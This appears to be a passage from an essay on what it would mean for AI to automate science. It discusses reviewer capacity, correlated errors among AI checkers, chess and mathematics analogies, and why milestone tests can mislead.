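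Extra output could do harm if reviewers can't keep up with it. Suppose a field gets 100 papers a month, 20 of them good, and its reviewers can read 100 carefully. AI then raises the total to 400, of which 40 are good. If the reviewers still read 100, picked at random, they will find about 10 good papers instead of 20, even though the field is producing twice as many.

AI could also do some of the checking. If it screened out half of the 360 weak papers and kept all the good ones, the reviewers would find about 18 good papers, nearly as many as before. AI has already shown some ability to check work, for instance by helping people find problems in Masullo's 940-page proof.

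Several AI reviewers may not be much better than one. Two reviewers that each miss 20% of errors will together miss only 4% if their mistakes are unrelated, but the full 20% if they miss the same errors. Idrissi asks two or three models to find faults in promising arguments, but he warns that the models' errors are not independent and still reads the arguments himself.

Checking papers is a human activity that science needs, so AI that leaves it to people doesn't meet a strict reading of Karnofsky's definition. Trials and regulation mostly affect the forecast rather than whether AI meets the definition. Drug trials would still take time even if AI did every human job, and a government could require human approval no matter how good the AI was.

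### No single process to automate

Information Matters' *In defense of human led science* (2026) argues that talk of "accelerating science" confuses science with its products. Science also involves judging which questions matter, asking whether an experiment should be done, and arguing with critics and with the people it affects. If so, there is no single process for AI to take over, and there may be no clear moment when AI has taken over science.

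In chess, unlike in research, the rules settle who has won. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask in *After Math* whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people say chess and Go have been. Tao suggests in his slides that it is not, because the supply of problems is infinite and there is no limit to how hard they can be.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Terence Tao* discusses how correct theories can take decades or longer to confirm, and how Copernicus's Sun-centred model at first made worse predictions than the one it replaced. An AI with an equally good idea might look like a failure for years, so the milestone could pass unnoticed.

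People could also declare the milestone too early, because any precise test measures a stand-in for what they care about. Bodkin and colleagues quote an AI researcher who said of automated AI R&D that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the actual danger. A company could pass a test based on solved problems or finished tasks while its staff still made every important decision.

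A change can be real even if its boundary is vague. Historians agree that the Industrial Revolution happened, though they disagree about when it began. Cotra's removal test can also show how far a field has moved without defining an exact end point. But the test needs a measure of output, which raises the question of understanding again. If output means correct theorems, AIs could probably keep producing some after every mathematician had left. But if it means ideas that mathematicians understand, removing the mathematicians would always reduce output to zero, however good the AIs became. Two people could therefore agree about everything AI can do in mathematics and still disagree about whether it had automated any of it, so anyone betting on the milestone has to specify which output counts.
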